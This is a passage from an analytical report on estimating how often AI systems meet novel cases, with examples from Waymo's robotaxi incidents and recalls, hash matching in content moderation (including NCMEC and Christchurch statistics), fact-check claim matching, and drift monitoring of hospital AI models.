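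Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and sometimes to ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Some lights failed around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 5 PM, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual volume and answers took longer to arrive. Some cars waited at dark intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 PM.

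Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the commission's definition of a "stoppage event", in which a car can't proceed without outside help. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, staff or others retrieved the car manually. Waymo knows of two cars that first responders had to move.

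Waymo cautions that dark traffic lights did not cause all 1,593 stops. The total may include cars stopped in ordinary traffic jams, at congested merges or behind another stationary vehicle. For some stops, Waymo also cannot tell whether the remote advice was needed unless an expert reviews them. The total is therefore a poor estimate of how often the cars could not handle dark traffic lights on their own.

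The evening was new because so many cars requested help at once. Suppose 70 agents each take one minute per request (the speed is invented, and the staffing figure is from two months later). They can answer 60 requests a minute promptly, but at 80 a minute the queue grows by ten cars every minute. After 15 minutes, 150 cars are waiting, and the next one to request help will wait more than two minutes. Increasing requests by a third has turned a short pause into a reportable stop, although the view from each car is the same as before.

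Counting situations as one car sees them would miss the overload of remote agents. The blackout contained no novelty if the kind of situation is "dark traffic light", but it contained one new event if the definition includes the state of the fleet, such as "dark traffic light while requests exceed what agents can answer". Counting every stop would give 1,593 events, but the stops were not independent. A single car could have passed a test at one dark light a thousand times without giving any warning of the overload.

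The count depends just as much on which record is used. For the same evening, one state agency counts 1,593 events and another counts at most 63. The lower figure follows California's new definition, under which an immobilization counts only if a person has to retrieve or drive the car. Fewer than 4% of the stops ended that way, and some of those cars were parked out of the flow of traffic.

Waymo has since changed its cars and procedures. An alert now goes off when requests about dead traffic lights suddenly increase, and staff can mark a region as blacked out so that cars there request advice less often. These changes may well prevent a repeat of the failure, but they would not necessarily help in an earthquake or a mobile network failure, when hundreds of cars could also need advice at once.

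### Failures on familiar kinds

Most of Waymo's publicized trouble in 2026 involved situations the company already knew about. For example, its cars kept passing school buses illegally after a recall and a software update. Tech Brew notes that the industry doesn't count many such incidents as edge cases because they are relatively common. Koopman's definition of an edge case would include them. In the harm formula, these failures belong to the familiar part, (1 − r) × f₀ × s₀, so a lower novelty rate would not have prevented them.

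All seven companies assured Senator Edward J. Markey that their cars would reject dangerous advice from remote assistants. His office cites the January incident in Austin, in which an assistant gave a car a wrong answer, as a reason to doubt this. A car can more easily reject a suggested path that runs into a cyclist than a wrong answer about what it is looking at, because it was already unsure when it asked.

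Problems in freeway construction zones followed a similar course from May to November 2026. On May 18, Waymo cars drove into active construction zones, and restrictions and corrective measures followed. In June the company recalled thousands of cars. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars driving past ramp-closure signs. In November three more cars entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and another appeared to try to get around a highway patrol car holding back traffic.

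California barred Waymo from its freeways on November 11. In KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, a DMV spokesperson said that "recurring incursions" into zones with workers and equipment posed an imminent hazard. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its markets, the second such halt in California that year.

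Waymo issued two more recalls on November 20, one for entering closed freeway lanes and one for mishandling manual traffic control (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). The recalls covered all 4,488 vehicles, and the traffic-control defect was that cars did not stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). Hale (*Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, 2026) counts 11 entries into closed lanes and reports that Waymo had no final fix as of November 28.

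These closures may have been novel at a finer grain, since crews set out cones in different patterns and the November layout may have differed from anything in the June fix. Waymo could check this by running the updated software on recordings of the May closures. If the cars now stop correctly there but fail on the November layouts, "freeway closure" is too broad a kind. If they still fail on the May recordings, the fix did not work even for closures the engineers already had recordings of. Until someone publishes such a comparison, the regulator's word "recurring" is the better description, because Waymo had already treated the closures as one defect and recalled its cars for it.

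Recalls and investigations can't show that most failures are familiar, however, because regulators look for patterns of similar events. A hundred cars that each fail once in a different strange situation may produce no recall, while 11 similar mistakes produce one that covers the whole fleet. The public record therefore overrepresents familiar failures, and would do so even if novel ones caused more harm in total.

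As with the stopped school buses, a rate for either sort would also need to be per closure the cars met rather than per mile they drove.

### Curated long-tail data

Companies also search their driving logs for rare scenes to train and test on. Because they know how much driving they searched, they can report the share they kept. These shares are the most precise figures for rare situations in driving, but they only measure how often scenes match the search criteria.

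*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset of 4,021 scenes from Waymo's logs, each 20 seconds long. The method for finding the scenes combines rules with an AI model that can interpret images. The rules use labels that software had already attached to the recordings, such as the positions and paths of other road users. In a check on 6,391,012 miles of recent driving, the method picked out 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers then kept about 30% of these, leaving roughly 0.03% of the total.

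A large fleet meets such scenes often, even though they make up only 0.03% of the miles driven. At an assumed average speed of 20 mph, a 20-second scene covers about a ninth of a mile, which works out to one scene every 370 miles or so. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would meet about 11,000 such scenes a week.

The 0.03% is mostly made up of rare scenes of kinds that somebody had already described, so it is not a novelty rate. Xu and colleagues sorted the scenes into 11 categories, nearly all with written criteria, such as cyclists losing control nearby, animals on the road, or a car cutting in aggressively from the next lane. A search based on such rules can miss a new kind of scene that matches none of them, and an object that the labeling software failed to detect may not trigger any rule. One category, "Others", holds scenes that fit none of the other ten. Its share of a random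 sample of driving would be closer to a novelty rate, with those ten as the reference set.

Xu and colleagues also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google AI model, to score scenes from several driving datasets for rarity, from 0 to 100. Their own dataset scored highest, with an average of about 93 for its rarest tenth of scenes. The scoring instructions combined complexity, risk and long-tail factors, so a dangerous but common scene could get a high score. The comparison supports the claim that the dataset is harder than the others, but it doesn't show how often the dataset's scenes occur.

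Other teams define long-tail, or rare, situations differently. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) introduces a dataset of a thousand nine-second scenarios. It includes accidents, road closures and bad weather, as well as anything outside the most common categories that together make up 80% of nuScenes, an older public dataset. Overtaking and changing lanes therefore count as long-tail, as does night driving, since 88% of nuScenes scenes take place by day. Tech Brew reports that Laura Major, Motional's chief executive, has said less than 1% of the data from the company's fleet is helpful.

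| Rule for keeping a scene | Share of driving data |
|---|---|
| Outside the common 80% of nuScenes, by time of day | 12% |
| "Helpful" to Motional | Under 1% |
| Matches Waymo's automatic criteria | 0.1% |
| Also passes Waymo's human review | 0.03% |

The highest figure is 400 times the lowest. Differences between the roads may account for some of this, but night driving alone would make up a larger share than everything Waymo kept. A percentage for "long-tail" driving therefore needs to be reported with the rule used to select that driving.

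Waymo's criteria also show that its researchers had listed three kinds of hazard before the company issued recalls over them. The criteria, which Xu and colleagues published in October 2025, include road closures from construction zones, uniformed people directing traffic, and flooded roads. In 2026 Waymo issued recalls over closed freeway lanes, police hand signals and flooded lanes. The dataset is for outside researchers, so its contents don't prove that the cars on the road had trained on such scenes.

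## Content moderation: new material against known material

Online platforms keep part of their reference set as a list. When moderators confirm that an image or video breaks the rules, the platform can store a short numerical fingerprint of it, called a hash, and compare later uploads with the stored hashes. A violating upload that matches nothing on the list is new relative to it, so the share of violating uploads without a match is a novelty rate. This measures novelty more directly than anything in the driving records. But platforms can calculate the rate only for the violations they find, and they find known material much more easily than new material.

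### How a hash decides what is new

An exact hash, such as SHA-256, turns the bytes of a file into a fixed-length number. Identical files always give the same number, and changing a single byte gives an unrelated one. Exact matching therefore treats the same photo saved in a different file format as new.

A perceptual hash describes what the picture looks like. PDQ, which Facebook developed for images, works roughly as follows:

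1. It converts the image to shades of gray and shrinks it to 64 × 64 pixels.
2. It breaks this small image down into patterns of light and dark, from coarse to fine, and keeps 256 of the coarser ones.
3. It writes a 1 for each pattern whose value is above the median and a 0 for each of the others, which gives a hash of 256 bits.
4. To compare two images, it counts the positions where their hashes differ. If the count is below a threshold, the images match.

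The count of differing bits and the threshold play the roles of D and δ in Boult and colleagues' definition of novelty, so the threshold determines how different an image must be to count as new. Two studies of WhatsApp tip lines, phone numbers where people can forward doubtful messages to fact-checkers, used PDQ with different thresholds. Kazemi, Garimella and colleagues (2022), in *Tiplines to uncover misinformation on encrypted platforms*, matched images whose hashes differed in fewer than 31 bits. Hale, Belisario and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Misinformation Claims During the 2022 Brazilian General Election*, required a similarity of 0.7, which allows up to 76 differing bits. An image that is 50 bits from its nearest neighbor would count as new only under the first rule.

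Kazemi and colleagues studied a tip line that ran for four months around India's 2019 election. They counted its messages first by exact matching and then by near matching. For texts, they did the near matching with a language model that compares meanings.

| | Received | Distinct by exact matching | Distinct by near matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | 88,662 | 37,823 (43%) | 20,856 (24%) |
| Images | 48,978 | 34,655 (71%) | 23,597 (48%) |

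The log started empty, so every distinct item was new when it first arrived and everything else was a repeat. Each percentage is therefore also the average novelty rate over the four months. Counting near matches as repeats cuts the rate for texts almost in half.

The threshold doesn't always matter this much. Hale and colleagues used a similar tool, TMK, to group videos from WhatsApp and the short-video app Kwai. Raising TMK's similarity threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 made no relevant difference to the results.

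### Child sexual abuse material

US companies must report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) when they become aware of it. NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. The companies' reports contained 61.8 million files, most of them images and videos.

| | Files in 2025 | Unique files | Unique share |
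|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 29.4 million | 13.9 million | 47% |
| Videos | 26.3 million | 7.3 million | 28% |

(NCMEC gives 48% for images, but its rounded counts come to 47%.)

The 28% is an upper limit on the share of videos that NCMEC had never received before, because a video that first circulated years ago and came back in 2025 still counts as one of that year's unique videos. NCMEC mentions one child whose images have circulated for 20 years and appeared more than 1.4 million times in its reports. The limit depends on how NCMEC decides that two files are the same. The figures don't provide a lower limit. A Good–Turing estimate would need the number of files that companies reported exactly once, and NCMEC gives only the totals.

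Changes in reporting also affect the ratio. Fight the New Drug, a campaign group, notes that reports fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, partly because companies could now bundle reports about viral content. If bundling also removes repeated files from the count, the unique share rises without any increase in new material. NCMEC warns in *Data Insights* that its figures show only the level of reporting, not how much material exists. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) found that about half of the companies it examined either disclosed no data or released data with severe quality problems.

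What counts as known also differs between companies. By the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies, while just over 300 companies sent it reports that year. Its analysts review an item at least three times before they add it to the shared list. A video can therefore be known to NCMEC but not yet on the list, and new to a platform that doesn't use the list. Platforms also add to the list. Google says in its *Transparency Report* that it may hash newly identified material and share the hash through NCMEC. The number of hashes a company contributes is therefore a partial count of what was new to it.

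The best-known estimate of a novelty rate in this area comes from Facebook's analysis of the child-exploitation material it reported to NCMEC in October and November 2020. According to Meta's *Analyzing the intention behind harm in order to prevent it*, more than 90% was the same as, or visually similar to, material already reported, so less than 10% was new. Copies of six videos made up more than half of the total.

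Those six videos greatly lower the rate of new material. If they made up exactly half of the material and exactly 10% of the total was new, then 20% of the rest was new. In a different two months, without a video that spread so widely, the rate could have been twice as high. Meta cautions against treating its findings as a precise measure.

The National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *Empty Promises Tracker* (2024) calls Meta's use of the figure "wildly deceptive" and points to the company's automated detection. Detection matters because a system that relies on matching will mostly find known material. Suppose, with invented figures, that Facebook catches 95% of known items and 20% of new ones. If it reported 90 known items and 10 new ones, users would have uploaded about 95 known items and 50 new ones, so the true novelty rate would be about 35%, not 10%. An OOD detector with an unknown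 true-positive rate has the same problem. Facebook's figure is best read as the novelty rate of the material it caught.

### One attack, hundreds of versions

On March 15, 2019, a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the killings live on Facebook. According to the company's account, *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019), the video was viewed fewer than 200 times during the broadcast, and nobody reported it until 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. Facebook removed the video after the police contacted the company, then hashed it so that its systems could block copies.

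In the first 24 hours, Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload and removed about 300,000 others after users posted them. It found more than 800 visually distinct versions. Some people had edited the video to defeat the matching. Others had filmed a television or recorded their own screen, and websites had re-cut the footage, without meaning to evade detection.

How much novelty this involved depends on what one counts.

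| What counts as new | Number | Share of about 1.5 million copies |
|---|---|---|
| The event | 1 | Under one in a million |
| A visually distinct version | Over 800 | About 0.05% |
| A copy that Facebook didn't block at upload | About 300,000 | 20% |

The last two rows differ so much because copies of a version go unmatched until somebody finds it and adds its hash. On average, about 375 copies got past the upload check for every distinct version. If Facebook had added hashes faster, the 20% would have been lower, even with the same uploads. An unmatched share therefore depends on how fast the platform adds hashes as well as how new the material is.

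The count of 800-odd versions also depends on how the matcher compares videos. Facebook started matching soundtracks as well, which caught many "new" versions that looked too different for the visual system but sounded the same as known copies. Facebook's *Update on New Zealand* (2019) adds that the company shared the versions through a database run by an industry group, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, so other members could recognize a version that had never appeared on their own sites.

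None of these figures includes copies that Facebook failed to find. According to the Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises*, the company later reported removing 4.5 million items related to the attack, but that total covers a longer period and may include more than copies of the video.

A hash match also doesn't determine what the platform should do. Just Security's *Scramble to Erase New Zealand Attack Videos Exposes Pitfalls Too* warns that hashing can lead platforms to remove news reporting by mistake. Facebook prohibited even news excerpts of the attack videos, so every match called for the same response. Where a platform allows news use, the same footage can need to be removed from one post and left up in another, so a hash of the footage alone groups together situations that need different responses.

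### Claims that fact-checkers have seen before

Fact-checkers face the same question about claims instead of files. *Claim Matching Beyond English to Scale Global Fact-Checking* (Kazemi, Garimella and colleagues, 2021) defines claim matching as finding pairs of messages that one fact-check can address. This definition groups messages by the response they need, so a Hindi message can match an English one that shares no words with it.

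A tip line can answer a known claim immediately, but Shahi and Hale (2025) found in *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* that a new claim generally takes a couple of days. Reply time could therefore serve as a rough measure of novelty, since an answer within seconds usually means that the system found a match.

The obvious figure to want is the share of incoming claims that someone had already checked. Several published percentages look like this share but have a different denominator:

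- In March 2021, 74% of the "frequently forwarded" messages that people sent to a Spanish fact-checker had a link to one of its investigations, according to Maldita.es' *Disinformation on WhatsApp* (2021). An investigation that the message itself prompted would count too, and these were messages that people had already forwarded at least five times.
- Almost one in four fact-checks of political speech concerns a repeated falsehood, according to the International Fact-Checking Network's *Study on repeated falsehoods in politics* (2024). This is a share of what fact-checkers chose to publish, and they may skip many repeats.
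- Of 119 popular groups of texts in public WhatsApp chats in India, Kazemi and colleagues could match 12, or 10%, to a fact-check or a fact-checked tweet. These checks came from the same few months and could have appeared after the message.

The timing of submissions gives a rough estimate of how often a popular claim arrives after its check is ready. Kazemi and colleagues found 257 groups of at least five different messages that made a checkable claim. On average, half of a group's submissions arrived within 5 hours and 90% within 128 hours. If a check takes two days, as on the 2021 tip lines, between 10% and 50% of the submissions arrive after it is ready. At least half would therefore have come too early for an answer, even though 97% of the 9,604 submissions in these groups repeated a claim the tip line had already received. The estimate combines data from two different elections and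 leaves out claims that very few people sent.

Most of the distinct claims are these unpopular ones. On the Brazilian tip lines, which received 49,422 submissions in 2022, 78% of the groups that Hale and colleagues formed contained a single item. The number of distinct texts grew almost linearly with the number of users, even when the researchers put the users in random order. They conclude that the tip lines were far from saturated. Eriksson's test for a heavy tail supports that conclusion. With 78% of groups containing a single item, doubling the number of submissions would increase the number of groups by about 72%.

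Some of these singletons are probably repeats that the matching model missed. The model in the Indian study had an F1 score of 0.73, where 1 would mean no errors, on a test of whether two messages make the same claim. A journalist who reviewed 559 of its larger groups found that 98% were coherent, so the model rarely merged different claims. But that review couldn't detect repeats that the model had left in groups of their own. Many submissions also contain no claim. For example, the largest group in Brazil consisted of 858 messages thanking the fact-checkers.

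Material that is familiar on one channel is often new on another. Hale and colleagues compared what people sent to the tip lines with what they sent to a chatbot run by Brazil's election authority. Of 8,389 videos, 18% appeared in both, as did 1% of images and less than 0.01% of texts. The texts were hard to compare because they averaged 637 characters on the tip lines and only 35 on the chatbot, so the software may have missed some that were about the same rumor.

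The match rate can also be close to zero because most of the material contains no violations. The British fact-checkers at Full Fact compare 40 to 80 recent fact-checks with up to 100,000 sentences from the media each day, and they expect only a few matches, according to their paper *Towards a common definition of claim matching*. Most of those sentences contain nothing that needs checking, so the 99.9% or more without a match can't all be counted as new falsehoods. The unmatched share is a novelty rate for violations only if everything else has been removed first.

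Even a perfect match to known material has no effect unless somebody acts on it. *Can WhatsApp benefit from debunked fact-checked stories to reduce misinformation?* (2020) found that people in Brazil and India kept sharing misinformation widely in public groups after well-known agencies had debunked it. These failures involve familiar kinds of material, as the school bus failures did.

### Novelty that people create

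When a platform blocks an image or a phrase, some people alter it until it gets through. These new versions replace the blocked one among the uploads that reach the site. A better filter can therefore raise the share of novel material in those uploads.

Good–Turing assumes that the next case comes from the same source as the log, and an event like the Christchurch attack breaks that assumption. A log from the day before would have given no sign that 800 versions of one video were coming, and a log from the day after would have suggested that such versions were common, which was true only until people lost interest. Platforms can partly deal with this by publishing one rate for new events or originals, which shows how often moderators need to make a fresh judgment, and another for new versions of known items, which shows how well the matching software handles them.

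Generative AI makes it easy to produce material with no earlier copy, and a hash list can't match an image created after the list was compiled. It also makes the two rates harder to tell apart, because offenders use AI to alter existing images of known victims, which creates new files from old material.

The evidence supports a smaller effect on match rates than the headline figures suggest. NCMEC counted 4,700 AI-related reports in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. But 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon and concerned suspected abuse material in AI training data. That material may well be old photographs that match a hash list perfectly. NCMEC counted more than 182,000 reports about offenders who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse material.

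Counts of files are more useful here. NCMEC staff classed more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated between January 2023 and December 2025, according to its *Generative AI* page. Even if all had arrived in 2025 and no two were alike, they would have made up less than 1% of that year's 21.2 million unique images and videos. Identified AI material therefore can't yet have lowered the overall match rate by much.

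The true number could be much higher. Companies marked only about 11,000 files as AI-generated over the same three years, 7% of the number that NCMEC's staff identified, and the staff can also miss some. AI-generated material is also growing fast. HEJNU's *AI accelerates online child sexual exploitation as global reports surge* cites a 26,385% rise in AI-generated abuse videos found by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, in its latest yearly comparison. This increase, by a factor of about 265, suggests a very small starting count. To measure the effect directly, platforms would have to publish match rates separately for AI-generated and other material.

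### Classifiers and later material

Platforms use classifiers to look for violations that match no hash, but these depend on past examples too. Facebook's systems did not flag the Christchurch broadcast. Rosen explains that the systems needed many thousands of examples of a type of content to learn to detect it, and that videos like this one were rare. More sensitive systems might also have flagged thousands of streams of violent video games, making the real emergencies harder to find.

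A platform can measure how quickly a classifier goes out of date by training it on material up to a certain day and testing it on each later month. The result also depends on how many of each month's violations are copies of training items. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of copies and 40% of new items (invented figures). If 80% of a month's violations are copies, it catches 84% overall. If copies fall to 60% a few months later, it catches 73%, even though it is no worse on either kind of material. If the catch rate on new items also falls from 40% to 30%, the later material has become harder as well. A single accuracy curve can't separate these two causes, so the test set needs a label for whether each item matches the training data.

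Public records in the European Union do not label moderated content as new or already known. The Digital Services Act requires all but the smallest online platforms to explain their moderation decisions and send these statements of reasons to a public database run by the European Commission. Each statement gives the type of violation, whether the content was illegal or only against the platform's terms, and whether automated tools detected it or made the decision. The platforms also publish regular reports with totals and error rates for their automated tools.

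These records can show that a platform removed more hate speech this month, or that software found most of it, but not how much of it was new. A hash match and a classifier flagging a new video both count as automated detection, and a user can report either an old hoax or a new one. Researchers can't check for duplicates because the database doesn't contain the removed content or its hash. If it had a field for whether each item matched a known one, and on which list, they could calculate a novelty rate for each platform and type of violation, though only for the violations that the platform found.

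## Medical AI: drift monitoring in hospitals

A hospital can check an AI model's predictions against what later happened to the patient, which few online platforms can do. But most monitors that hospitals and researchers use compare groups of patients. They can detect distribution shift, such as a difference between this month's patients and last year's, but not whether any single patient was of a kind new to the model. The number of drift alarms therefore doesn't measure how often the model receives novel cases.

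### What a monitor compares

| What the monitor compares | Example | When the data arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Patient mix | Age, sex, arrival from a nursing home | On admission |
| Inputs | Scanner model, image features, missing lab results | When the model runs |
| Model outputs | Share of patients above the alert threshold | When the model runs |
| Outcomes | Confirmed sepsis, death within two weeks | Days to months later |

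Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, built a monitor for a model that predicts whether a hospital patient will die within two weeks. They used records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals from 2010 to 2020, and simulated daily monitoring as follows:

1. A neural network trained on earlier patients reads each record, and the monitor keeps only the network's outputs.
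2. The monitor collects these outputs over the past 14 days, roughly the average length of stay.
3. It measures how far they are from the outputs for earlier patients, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).
4. It raises an alarm if chance would rarely produce so large a gap.

MMD turns each case into a list of numbers, averages the lists within each group and measures the distance between the two averages. To find out how large a distance chance alone would produce, the monitor pools the cases and splits them at random into two new groups many times. If 9 of 999 random splits give a distance at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (1 + 9)/(1 + 999), or 1%.

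An alarm means that the two groups probably came from different mixes of patients. It doesn't identify what changed or show that the predictions got worse. Even if the mix of patients stays the same, a daily test at the usual 5% threshold gives false alarms on about 18 days a year, and a daily test at 1% gives them on about four. These tend to come on consecutive days, because each 14-day window shares 13 days with the next. Subasri and colleagues got the best results from retraining at the 1% threshold.

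### One unfamiliar patient

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) shows how large a change must be for such monitors to detect it. The study used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario. The researchers compared sets of 4,000 images and created artificial drift by replacing part of one set with images from a single group of patients.

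The smallest change tested in the experiment was replacing 5% of the images, or 200 of 4,000. The most sensitive monitor detected this when the new images came from patients aged 18 to 35, whose share rose from 6% to about 11%. For patients over 65, 30% of the images had to be replaced before the change was detected, which raised that group's share from 62% to about 73%. A single patient with a new disease changes a set of 4,000 by 0.025%, 1/200 of the smallest change tested.

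Drift is harder to detect with fewer images. When Kore and colleagues added male patients to a set of 4,000 images, the monitor detected the change only when they replaced 40% of them, and with 500 images it never detected the change. The hospital system produced about 4,000 usable X-rays a month, but a hospital that takes 20 a day would need more than six months to collect that many.

Some changes are also hard to monitor directly. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* points out that hospitals often don't measure the attributes that define a vulnerable subgroup, so they can't track that subgroup's share of patients.

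The Mayo Clinic checks individual cases for some kinds of novelty. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes its monitoring of 17 radiology algorithms that together run more than 10,000 times a week. Staff get an alert when a scan comes from a new scanner model, or when a measurement falls outside the range seen before. Dividing the number of alerts by the number of runs would give a novelty rate, although Cook and colleagues don't report one. This rate could miss a new disease on a familiar scanner, since every recorded setting could be normal.

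One of these algorithms, which outlines arteries in the head and neck, often failed to produce any output, and staff then needed a median of 44 minutes per case instead of 19. Each failure looked unique when staff reported it, and only the annual review showed that most came from the very large images and thin slices of new "photon-counting" CT scanners. The clinic stopped sending such scans to the algorithm while it developed a new model. This prevented failures but also kept the unfamiliar scans out of the algorithm's log, so a novelty rate computed from the log would fall even though the hospital was still taking such scans.

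A change can also stop cases from reaching an algorithm, so that none are logged. Technologists renamed a type of MRI scan, the routing software no longer recognized it, and weekly runs of another Mayo algorithm dropped to zero. A monitor that compares inputs would have had no inputs to compare, but a count of runs revealed the problem.

### COVID-19 as a new disease

In March 2020, hazy patches in both lungs, uncommon before the pandemic, became much more frequent in the Mississauga X-rays, and fewer patients came in with other conditions. Kore and colleagues say that both changes were obvious to radiologists.

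Researchers followed a classifier that looks for 14 findings in chest X-rays. They measured its accuracy mainly by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with a condition above a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The classifier's AUROC stayed roughly level through the first wave of COVID-19. A monitor that combined image features with the classifier's outputs did detect the drift, but with a delay.

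The monitor's design caused some delay. It compared 500 images from a recent 30-day period with 500 from an earlier one, with a 30-day gap between the periods, so two weeks into the pandemic, about half of the recent period still predated it. When fewer patients came in, the researchers sometimes had to lengthen the periods to find 500 images.

The stable AUROC doesn't show that the classifier handled COVID-19 well. The disease was not one of its 14 labels, so it could score well by detecting a lung opacity without identifying the cause. The answers it was scored against also came from software that reads radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues warn that drift can affect such software too. An average over many findings can also hide changes in individual ones. In one of their simulations, the aggregate scores changed by less than 3% while the scores for single findings varied more.

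Subasri and colleagues found no shift in the Toronto records when they compared the whole pandemic period with earlier data, but with 14-day windows they found shifts in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's initial lockdown. The longer comparison may have diluted the April shifts with data from quieter months.

The correct predictions for COVID-19 patients also changed later. *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality* (Shappell, Klompas and colleagues, 2023) covers 431,017 admissions to five Massachusetts hospitals from March 2020 to November 2022. Mortality from sepsis associated with the virus fell from 33.4% in the first quarter of the study to 14.9% in the last. A model that had learned the early death rate would have overestimated the later risk more than twofold. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives a similar warning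 about models trained on patients from before vaccination. If the later patients looked the same on admission, a monitor that compares only inputs or outputs would not detect the change.

### Sepsis alerts in 2020

The outputs of some models changed within weeks. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used program that warns staff when a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They lined up the hospitals by the date of the first COVID-19 case.

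| Week beginning | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Day of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 28 days after | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |

Part of the increase came from hospitals canceling planned operations, which left fewer patients on the wards. The missing patients tend to be healthier. If none of them would have set off an alert, the earlier 953 alerts would have come from 6,634 patients, a rate of 14%. The cancellations can explain a rise from 9% to at most 14%. The rest of the rise, to 21%, reflects 410 additional alerts a day among fewer patients.

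These additional alerts may have been correct. Wong and colleagues didn't measure the model's accuracy, and Shappell and colleagues found sepsis associated with the virus in 28% of admissions with COVID-19. But many hospitals' sepsis procedures assume a bacterial infection and may not suit COVID-19 patients. If cases that need different responses count as different kinds of case, viral sepsis could be a new kind for the hospital even when the model's score was right.

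Monitoring the alert share could have detected this quickly. Two weeks after the first case, the average hospital in the study had about 286 patients and 43 alerts a day. At the old rate it would have had 27, give or take about 10, so one day's data would have been enough to detect the change without waiting for any diagnoses. The number of alerts was less useful at first because it fell slightly in the second week as patients left. At the University of Michigan, nurses reported too many alerts, and the hospital paused the alerts three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient.

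### How long confirmed outcomes take

To find out whether a model has become less accurate, a hospital needs confirmed outcomes. Suppose a sepsis model used to catch 90% of cases and now catches 80%. The number of confirmed sepsis cases needed to notice is

n = [1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))]²/(p₀ − p₁)²,

where p₀ is the old sensitivity (the share of true cases that the model catches) and p₁ is the new one. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall. With p₀ = 0.9 and p₁ = 0.8, n is 86. This assumes that the hospital knows the old figure exactly. If it has to estimate both figures from samples of equal size, it needs 199 cases from before the change and 199 from after it.

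The wait depends on how common the condition is. For a hospital with 10,000 admissions a year (an assumed size), it looks like this:

| Condition | Cases a year | Wait for 86 cases | Wait for 199 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterial sepsis, 7.1% of admissions | 710 | 6 weeks | 15 weeks |
| Sepsis, 3.3% of admissions | 328 | 3 months | 7 months |
| A condition in 1 of 1,000 admissions | 10 | 9 years | 20 years |

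The 7.1% comes from Shappell and colleagues, and the 3.3% from *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, which counted 1,049 cases in 31,951 hospitalizations. The studies covered different hospitals and patients and defined sepsis differently, so a hospital should use its own sepsis rate to estimate the wait.

Failures on novel patients are much harder to notice this way. Suppose 2% of sepsis patients are of a new kind and the model misses all of them. Its overall sensitivity falls from 90% to 88.2%. Under the formula, detecting that drop requires about 2,300 cases, which takes seven years at 328 cases a year.

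Each outcome also arrives late, and the model can affect it. If an alert leads to treatment that prevents a patient from deteriorating, a correct warning can look like a false alarm. A hospital that checks a fixed mix of cases can also miss a drop in accuracy when its patient population changes. In an example from Kore and colleagues, staff check 90 men and 10 women each month, and the model is right about 83 of the men and 8 of the women, or 91% overall. If the patient mix reverses to 90% women, the monthly sample still gives 91%, but accuracy across all patients is 81%.

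Some AI tools also remove the human reading that their output would be checked against. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* discusses software that reports normal X-rays without a radiologist, and suggests having radiologists read a random sample of those X-rays. By the rule of three, if radiologists read 300 and find no mistakes, the software's error rate among the X-rays it called normal is probably below 1%.

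### Alarms without harm, and harm without alarms

In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI tools for 18 to 24 months after a large healthcare organization began using them. All four got worse, although nobody retrained them or changed their thresholds during that time.

| Tool | AUROC before release | AUROC after six months or more | Calibration slope before release | Calibration slope after six months or more | Delay before outcomes are known |
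|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 | 1–3 days |
| Sepsis risk | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 3–14 days |
| Diagnostic support | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 | 2–8 weeks |
| Risk from CT and MRI scans | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 | 7–30 days |

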